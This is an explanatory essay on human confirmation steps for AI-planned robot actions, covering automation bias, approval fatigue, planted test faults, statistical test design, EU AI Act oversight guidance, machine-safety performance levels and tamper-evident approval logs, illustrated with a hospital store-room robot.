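People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among pictures of overlapping everyday objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were equally visible in both conditions, but people who had seen dozens of pictures without one stopped searching sooner.

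Robot builders therefore face a trade-off. A better planner makes fewer mistakes, but the operator gets less practice and probably catches a smaller share of those that remain. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

Attention also fades during long periods of watching. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double jumps. In two-hour sessions, their detection rate had fallen by 10% to 15% after half an hour. This applies most directly to a person on the loop, who watches a robot that moves by itself. Someone who answers separate requests has more to do, but their shift can still be long. Aurora's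 remote specialists work 12-hour shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks.

### Approving by habit

An operator who doesn't trust the robot at all can still approve a bad plan, because after enough identical requests people press the button before looking at the picture. Mitchell and colleagues found this "approval fatigue" described mainly in reports about software agents, including developers' own accounts of supervising them. They also report that experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan says, and accept code because it passes automated tests.

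Hospitals have better figures, because their record systems count what doctors do with computer reminders. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. The study was observational, and some of the ignored reminders were surely useless. The clinicians were also ignoring warnings, whereas an operator who approves by habit ignores the content of a request. But the pattern is still a strong reason not to ask the technician about every box.

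### Hurrying

Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested time pressure in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. In one experiment, an automated aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter time made their decisions worse. In another, the advice came after they had inspected it, and the shorter time did not measurably worsen the decisions of participants who had the aid.

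Other studies have found conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, reviews these findings and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A builder therefore can't assume that doubling the time people have to decide will eliminate automation bias, although they do need enough time to look at what they are approving.

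Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it measures its remote agents by correctness and handling time. It also samples their answers for monthly coaching. Both measures are reasonable, but an agent who looks at the picture again to be sure takes longer, which counts against them whether or not they find anything. When assessing staff, a builder could ignore handling time for requests about dangerous actions.

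### Seeing too little from a distance

A colleague at the bench can lean over to check whether the bottle is capped, or smell the solvent, while a technician on another floor has only the picture the robot sends. If the picture doesn't show the top of the bottle, the technician can ask for another view, which takes effort, or assume the robot is right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied that choice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they followed its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

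That result supports making the check easy, although it comes from maze tasks and did not test distance itself. For the store-room robot, a close-up of the bottle's neck would help more than a paragraph on why the planner classified the bottle as closed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

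### Ten thousand plans

The rarity of errors also distorts what the operator learns from the job. In an invented example, a hospital's robots submit 10,000 plans, of which 50 are faulty. An operator who catches 70% of the faulty ones stops 35 and lets 15 through. (The volunteers searching for rare tools also found about 70%.)

Suppose the operator also rejects 2% of the 9,950 good plans, or 199 of them. Only 35 of the 234 rejections, about 15%, were then justified. The others lead to a puzzled call from the ward or a box left on the bench for no reason. The 15 faulty plans that got through may bring no complaint for weeks, since a bad plan doesn't always end in a spill. A sensible person would learn from this feedback to approve more.

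The table compares this careful operator with one who has relaxed and one who approves everything. The relaxed operator catches 40% of the faulty plans and rejects 0.5% of the good ones.

| Operator | Faulty plans let through | Good plans rejected | Share of rejections justified | Share of all decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 15 | 199 | 15% | 97.9% |
| Relaxed | 30 | 50 | 29% | 99.2% |
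| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | None made | 99.5% |

A manager who ranked these operators by how many correct decisions they made would get the order backwards. The person who approves everything scores highest because almost every plan is fine. The relaxed operator's rejections also seem better justified, but that operator lets through twice as many faulty plans.

Whether the careful operator is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. If each needless rejection wastes two minutes, the 199 of them waste about six and a half hours, or 11 minutes for every faulty plan stopped. That delay is much easier to justify if the faulty plans would spill solvent than if they would put a box on the wrong shelf.

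A better planner makes the feedback even more misleading. With 5 faulty plans in 10,000 and the same operator, fewer than 2% of the rejections would be justified. Managers can partly correct this by saying they expect needless rejections and by telling operators when a rejection was justified, since operators may otherwise never find out.

### Does the operator just take the blame?

Some critics think the approving human mainly serves to protect the company. The best-known version of this criticism is Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, even if the operator had little control over the system.

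The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits her description quite well. An Uber test car struck the pedestrian while the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and found no basis for charging the company. The NTSB also blamed the driver's inattention, but it faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

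Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which they believe companies use to make systems look safer than they are. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that rules on human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse in decision tasks, particularly where the AI was better than the person.

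Waymo wrote in its letter that it decertifies agents instantly for mistakes and retrains them before they return. This makes sense if an agent was careless or didn't know the rule. But if the picture was unclear or the question was confusing, retraining the agent doesn't fix either, and the next agent will face the same problem.

But the claim that human review doesn't catch errors goes too far. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than usual. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the result. (The mammography experiment is a warning against relying on expertise alone.)

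The review of combined performance also measures something different from what a robot builder needs to know. If it counts all errors equally, then by its measure the careful operator in the table made performance worse, lowering the share of correct decisions from 99.5% to 97.9%, even though that operator stopped 35 faulty plans. The review found gains from combining people and AI when the AI system was not better than the person, which suggests giving operators the decisions for which they have better information, as the Mars rover's drivers had.

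The blame-shifting criticism of a confirmation step is therefore strongest when the operator could not reasonably have given the right answer. After a wrong approval, an investigator should show the same screen to several other trained operators, mixed in with ordinary requests and with the same time limit. If many of them also approve, the fault lies mostly with the design.

### Warnings and training

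Telling operators about automation bias is probably the easiest remedy, and it is consistent with the AI Act's duty to keep them aware of it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested this remedy in *Automation Bias and Errors*, again with a simulated flight. People trained about the bias followed wrong advice less often, but the training did not help them notice problems that the automation had failed to report.

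So a hospital should train its technicians but expect only a partial benefit, because design and working conditions also cause automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue. For example, a technician who understands the bias still can't see a cap that is outside the frame.

### Asking what the operator sees

A confirmation screen can have people report what they see before they decide whether to approve. The store-room robot would show a live close-up and ask whether the bottle has a cap, with the answers "cap", "no cap" and "can't tell". It would show the plan only after the technician answers. If the planner has recorded a closed bottle and the technician answers "no cap", the software blocks the grasp, so the technician doesn't have to notice the contradiction.

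The evidence for asking people to make their own decision first is fairly good, and it agrees with Rieger and Manzey's result on late advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A builder who chooses the screen that operators like best may therefore choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

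A factual question can still be ambiguous, as the Austin case shows. The Waymo car's request for an observation combined two questions, so "no" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off or that the agent couldn't see any signals. Two separate questions with a "can't tell" option would have removed that ambiguity, though nobody knows yet whether it caused the error.

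Operators can also answer factual questions by habit, especially if nearly every bottle has a cap. Having them tap the cap in the on-screen picture instead would plausibly help, because that is difficult to do without looking, but the idea still needs testing.

Another option is to show people the arguments against the robot's proposal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. Showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong, but none of the methods tested had an overall advantage. Showing both sides could still be worthwhile before a rare and dangerous action, because it helps when the system is wrong.

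### Demanding more evidence to move than to wait

The car in Austin could have hit a child by driving on when it should have waited, whereas waiting needlessly would have delayed it by about a minute. The software should therefore require far more evidence to move than to stay where it is.

Suppose that, based on the car's cameras, there is a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whichever answer is right. A "No" is 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are active (98% against 2%). Dividing 9 by 49 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, so even after the "No" there is a 16% chance that the signals are active.

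If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 0.1%. A second "No" from a completely independent agent would lower that chance to about 0.4%, which is still too high. The car should wait until it sees the arms fold or the bus drive away.

The result depends on the car's own estimate. If the car had put the chance at 5% based on its cameras, one "No" would have lowered it to roughly 0.1%, and driving on would have been defensible. The NTSB has not published how confident the car was.

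No experiment in a working fleet seems to have tested this rule, and its support comes mainly from the arithmetic. It is easy to apply to the bottle. If the technician answers "no cap" or "can't tell", the arm should stay still. The robot should lift the bottle as a closed one only if the technician answers "cap" and a separate sensor agrees. The rule means more waiting, which is acceptable beside a bench but much less so at a dark junction with an ambulance behind.

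### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each independently catch 70% of faulty plans, only 9% get past both. On average, that is 4.5 of the 50 faulty plans, down from 15 with one reviewer. But if either reviewer can reject a plan, needless rejections nearly double, to about 394.

The two reviews may not be independent. Both reviewers look at the same picture and may make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other. If the second person catches only a fifth of what the first one missed, 12 faulty plans still get through. The experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also tested pairs, who were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice and to miss unannounced problems.

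A second reviewer is therefore worth adding only if that person works separately, without seeing the first answer, and preferably has a different view of the scene. For the bottle, a nurse in the store room would add more than a second technician at the same screen. Because so few people are available during a surge, a builder should reserve a second review for actions that could cause severe harm.

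### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect, partly to keep the screeners alert. A robot company can do the same by slipping faulty plans in among those an operator reviews, then telling the operator whether they caught them. Planted cases make faults less rare and provide feedback that real work often lacks.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested a related method in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Several other measures failed to stop people missing rare targets, but a short burst of practice helped. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right. The benefit carried over into a later period with rare targets and no feedback. However, the searches took place in a laboratory, and a hospital would have to find out how often to repeat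 the practice.

The planted plans must resemble real faults, since operators will soon recognise a crude fake and learn to catch only fakes. The gate must also mark them so that no approval can ever release one to the arm. Planted cases take up operators' time as well, so the software should stop sending them when the queue is long. (They also help to estimate how many faults an operator catches, which is a separate use.)

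### Fewer requests

Cutting out harmless requests should help with both habit and rarity, but it can also let faulty plans through unchecked. In the invented hospital, suppose the software asks about only 1,000 of the 10,000 plans, and that these contain 45 of the 50 faulty ones. The other 5 go ahead without anyone reviewing them.

If the operator still catches 70%, then 13.5 of the 45 get through, plus the 5 unseen ones, for a total of 18.5, which is worse than the original 15. The change helps only if the operator catches more than about 78%. That seems achievable, because faults now make up 4.5% of requests, up from 0.5%, and each request can have more time. More than half of all rejections would also be justified, so the operator would no longer learn from the feedback to approve. But a hospital should check that the catch rate does rise.

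The calculation also treats every fault as equally bad. If the 5 unseen faults put boxes on the wrong shelf and the 45 involve open bottles, even a modest rise is worth the exchange. If one of the 5 involves a needle hidden in a box, it may not be. It is therefore safer to choose which requests to remove by type of action, starting with those whose worst result is easy to correct, than by how often operators approve them. A high approval rate can mean that the requests are harmless or that operators have stopped checking them.

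## Testing the step and deciding how much safety credit it earns

A hospital can test whether its technicians still catch faulty plans by mixing plans with known faults into their ordinary requests and counting how many they miss. The result also limits how far a safety assessment may rely on the technicians. A good result can justify relying on them to make spills rarer, but not removing the equipment that stops the arm when someone comes near.

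### Why a checklist is not enough

A confirmation step is harder to test than a safety scanner because its performance depends on the technician, the screen, the planner and the workload together. An engineer can test a scanner on a workbench and expect another unit of the same model to behave the same way in the store room. A technician who spots an open bottle early in a shift may miss it at the end.

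*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight under Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseers know about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. This is cheap, but it may not show whether oversight reduces any risk. The list can also never be complete, since someone could always add another item, such as a required skill or a maximum shift length.

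The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers count how often the overseers detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This measures effectiveness directly, but it requires money and people trained in such studies. The results may also not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

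That trigger is too weak for dangerous robot actions. An operator who has the training and the stop button but approves everything would pass the checklist with a clear result. The checklist works better as a condition to meet before testing, because there is little point in planting faults if the screen can't show the top of a bottle.

Experiments are also easier with robots than in many other fields. Langer and colleagues point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer, whereas a bottle either has a cap or doesn't. The operator already works at a screen, so software can insert the faults and time the answers. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. This applies fully to robots, so the hospital should write down its pass marks before the test.

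Testing people in this way is still unusual in compliance work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists seven checks for human oversight and classes them all as controls (checks on procedures and safeguards) rather than tests. For technical robustness, it lists stress tests and deliberate fault injection. Planting faulty plans extends fault injection to the person who approves them. It is also consistent with *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, which treats oversight as a risk control the provider must verify.

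### A test procedure

1. **Choose faults that could do harm.** For the bottle, these include a missing cap, a hand near the gripper, or the waste bin as the destination in place of the shelf. Near misses and the planner's errors in simulation are good sources.
2. **Check that the screen shows each fault.** A few people with plenty of time should look first. If they can't find the fault, the builder has to fix the screen before testing anyone.
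3. **Set the pass marks** for missed faults, refused good plans and answer times.
4. **Mix the faults into ordinary requests at about the real rate.** If half the test plans are faulty, the operators will probably do better than they do at work.
5. **Count all three results.** An operator who refuses everything catches every fault, and one who studies each picture for five minutes creates a queue. The slowest answers matter as well as the typical one.
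6. **Repeat the test under load**, at the request rate of the worst hour, late in a shift and with the phone ringing.
7. **Repeat it after a change** to the planner, the screen or the staff.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends something similar in its guide to human oversight. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff. In the guide's example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

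The agency would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. This objection is serious for insulin. It is weaker for a robot whose gate can refuse every planted plan, although the software that marks those plans could fail. Test environments also have a drawback, because people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. A hospital could start with recorded pictures and a disconnected arm, then plant errors in live work once engineers have shown that the gate blocks every marked plan. A hospital that wants to follow the Spanish guide strictly should stop after the first stage.

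### How many faults to plant

If operators miss a share *m* of faults, the chance that they catch all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Even a team with a poor miss rate will sometimes get through a short test without a miss. The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 faults this gives 4.9%, and for 300 it gives 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer. The table also shows how a few misses change the limit.

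| Faults planted | Faults missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits apply only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 60 faults include ten each of six types, a test with no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any one type. It is better to devote most of the test to the fault that would do the most harm.

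The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if one technician is much less careful than the others. A standard correction divides the number of faults by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number each person sees and *r* measures how alike one person's answers are. If six technicians see ten faults each and *r* is 0.1, the 60 faults count as only about 32 independent ones, and even if the technicians catch them all, the true miss rate could still be about 9%. Testing more people with fewer faults each gives more information for the same work.

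Keeping faults rare makes the test longer. In the invented hospital, 4.5% of requests were faulty when the software requested confirmation only for riskier actions. At that rate, 60 faults need about 1,330 requests, or 11 hours at 30 seconds each, and 300 faults need about 56 hours. If the software requested confirmation for every plan, only 0.5% of requests would be faulty, and even 60 faults would take 100 hours.

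Comparing two screens takes even more faults. To tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable reliability, a builder needs about 430 faults for each screen. A single hospital probably can't run a test that large, but a manufacturer with many customers could.

### The Spanish guide and the draft European standard

AESIA wrote its guide as part of Spain's regulatory sandbox pilot, a supervised setting for trying out the AI Act's rules. The guide is not binding, and its December 2025 version predates the July 2026 amendment, after which the agency planned to update it. Besides forced errors, the guide recommends an interface suited to each kind of user, training followed by an assessment, and a way to switch the system off immediately.

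For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends a human in the loop who validates every action, even if there are many. This goes further than Article 14 and could encourage people to approve actions out of habit. The agency's reason, that some harm is hard to reverse, supports asking about the open bottle but is a weak reason to ask about every sealed box. The agency also uses "on the loop" to mean review after the action, so its advice against that arrangement doesn't apply to a supervisor who watches live and can stop the robot.

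The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards committee has since split it into three parts, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Part 1 now covers only logging and went out for public comment in May 2026. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German comment period for Part 3 ended on 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. Neither part appears to have become a final standard by early December.

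The contents list that DIN published for Part 3 has headings for the time available to react, overload and testing for automation bias, so the final text should be relevant to anyone testing a confirmation step. It includes three categories of oversight measure: review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It does not list prior approval as a separate category. The only heading about withholding unreviewed outputs concerns remote biometric identification, much as in Article 14 itself.

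Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies were aiming to finish their AI Act standards by the end of 2026 and would let six of the most delayed drafts skip a final vote. That schedule looks tight for a part whose comment period ended in October. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission has officially listed only the standard on quality management so far. Following the draft on human oversight therefore brings no legal presumption of compliance yet.

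### Machine safety rates the equipment

To reduce a machine's risks, safety engineers first design hazards out, then add protective equipment, and finally warn and instruct users. A confirmation step combines the last two measures. The lock that keeps the robot still is protective equipment, but releasing it safely depends on a person following instructions and paying attention.

ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, belongs to the second stage, according to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. It assigns each safety function a performance level according to how often the function may fail dangerously. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives these ranges:

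| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | One in 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Three in a million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in a million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million hours |

ISO 10218 sets out which safety functions industrial robots need and how reliable those functions must be. Part 1 of the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The robot maker Mitsubishi Electric explains that Part 2 sorts them into three classes: those always required, such as an emergency stop; those required only in some applications, such as monitoring that the arm stays still; and optional ones, such as slowing down near people.

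*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the robot-controls maker KEBA, gives the minimum as level d with a category 3 structure, in which no single fault disables the function. An alternative route allows fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 258 years. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports instead that the new edition has largely replaced the blanket requirement with a default level for each function. A builder should look up the level for each function, but level d is a fair benchmark for detecting people, limiting speed and making a protective stop.

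The standard may not cover the store-room robot, because Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. But a moving arm poses the same hazard there, and ISO 13849-1 applies to machine controls in general.

None of these ratings applies to a person's judgement. The reliability required of an emergency stop covers the circuit that stops the machine after someone presses the button, not the chance that nobody presses it. Similarly, a builder could earn a performance level for the lock that holds the arm until an approval arrives, but not for the technician's decision to approve.

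### Comparing missed faults with equipment failures

Human error rates are usually given per decision and equipment failure rates per hour, so comparing them requires an assumption about how often faults occur. If the robot submits one faulty request every 100 hours, an operator who misses 30% of faults, as the volunteers searching for rare tools did, approves one about every 330 hours.

Reliability engineers often start from lower error rates. SPAR-H, a method developed for US nuclear regulators, starts with 1 error in 100 for working out what is going on and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then adjusts for stress, time pressure and similar conditions. Judging whether a bottle is open is closer to working out what is going on. An operator who misses 1 fault in 100 would release a faulty plan every 10,000 hours, which just fails to reach even level a.

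To match level d, the operator would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 faults. Even if a hospital had such an operator, it could not prove this by testing, because the test would take about 30,000 planted faults without a miss.

The comparison is rough because not every faulty plan hurts someone, though a broken scanner is also harmless while nobody is near the arm. But the operators in these examples fall short of level d by a factor of 100 to 3,000, and more precise assumptions are unlikely to close that gap. A better planner would submit fewer faulty requests, but that improvement comes from the planner, and the operator might become less likely to catch the faults that remain.

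### How much credit the step can earn

A confirmation step should earn no credit for preventing the arm or the base from hitting someone. Automatic equipment can detect people and stop the robot far more reliably than an operator can, and it has to work even when the operator has just approved the movement. The step can earn some credit for protecting against hazards that safety-rated equipment doesn't detect, such as an open bottle of solvent.

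The safety credit for human approval should not exceed what the test supports. If the plausible miss rate is up to 10%, the safety assessment may assume that approval stops nine in ten of the faults tested. It should use the result from the worst working conditions, because faults may occur then. It also has to allow for failures of the gate, since the technician's correct answer doesn't help if the software moves the arm without waiting for it.

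| What could happen | What must protect people if the operator approves wrongly | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The arm or base hits someone | Presence detection, a speed limit and a protective stop | None |
| The gripper crushes a hand | A limit on force | None |
| Power or the network fails mid-lift | Brakes and a gripper that keeps its hold | None |
| An open bottle spills | A cap sensor, a limit on tilt, a spill tray and small quantities | Limited by the test result |
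| The robot throws away the wrong box | A bin that nobody empties until the next day | Limited by the test result |

The protection in the middle column should not depend on the camera or software that produced the plan. If the cap sensor uses the same picture as the planner and the technician, the assessment would count one check three times.

### Records that let someone reconstruct an approval

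In the Austin school bus case, investigators have not yet established what the remote agent could see or how long the agent looked. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether organisations can show what oversight looked like, not merely that it took place. A log entry that reads "approved, 10:42" records only that approval was given and when.

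AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one that finally took place. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1 on logging, has headings for events that help to analyse hazardous situations and events that point to a substantial modification. For a confirmation step, a useful record would contain the following:

| What to keep | What it can settle later |
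|---|---|
| The instruction, the plan, the fingerprint of the commands and the software versions | What exactly the operator approved |
| The planner's own record of the scene, such as "bottle, closed" | Whether perception or planning went wrong |
| The picture as displayed, when the camera took it, and the wording of the question | Whether the fault was visible |
| When the screen appeared, when the answer came, and any extra views the operator opened | Whether there was time to look |
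| A code for the operator, hours on shift and requests waiting | Whether workload played a part |
| The gate's last check, the commands released and what the arm did | Whether the robot did what the operator approved |
| Whether the fault was planted | Whether the case belongs in the test results |

The software should save the picture itself, since a link to a live camera won't later show the bench as it was. It should also save rejected and expired requests, because otherwise nobody can count the good plans the technicians refused.

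The record should be hard to change without anyone noticing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes tamper-evident logs among its checks. One way to make such a log is to include a fingerprint of the previous record in each new one. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the chain, as long as a copy of the latest fingerprint is stored somewhere they can't reach.

Such logs also allow close monitoring of the technicians, so the hospital should restrict who can link the codes to names. To check that the records work, it can pick a random approval from the previous month and ask an engineer who wasn't there to use them to reconstruct what the screen showed.

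### The store-room robot takes the test

Suppose ten technicians each receive six planted faults, all open bottles that the software has recorded as closed. The 60 faults are spread over about 1,330 requests. On a quiet day the technicians catch all 60 and refuse 25 good plans, or 2%. The hospital then repeats the test with new pictures at the request rate of its busiest morning, and the technicians miss three faults.

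The difference between no misses and three could easily be chance, so the hospital can't conclude that the workload caused the extra misses. It should still use the worse result. Three misses in 60 are consistent with a miss rate as high as 12.4%, and correcting for differences between technicians, again with *r* at 0.1, raises this limit to about 15%.

If the robot plans to lift an open bottle as if it were closed 45 times a year, approval might therefore let through up to seven of those plans. That is much better than 45, but hardly acceptable for solvent. A separate cap sensor that misses 1 open bottle in 20 would reduce the seven to about one every three years, if it doesn't tend to miss the same bottles as the technicians. Clear film over an open neck might fool both, so the hospital should include bottles with film in the next test.

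The tilt limit and the spill tray have to handle any open bottle that both checks miss. The scanner that stops the arm for people keeps its full performance level, regardless of the technicians' scores. If one missed bottle every three years is still too many, given the solvents on that bench, the hospital should have open containers removed from the robot's defined task and keep the robot away from any bottle that might be open.
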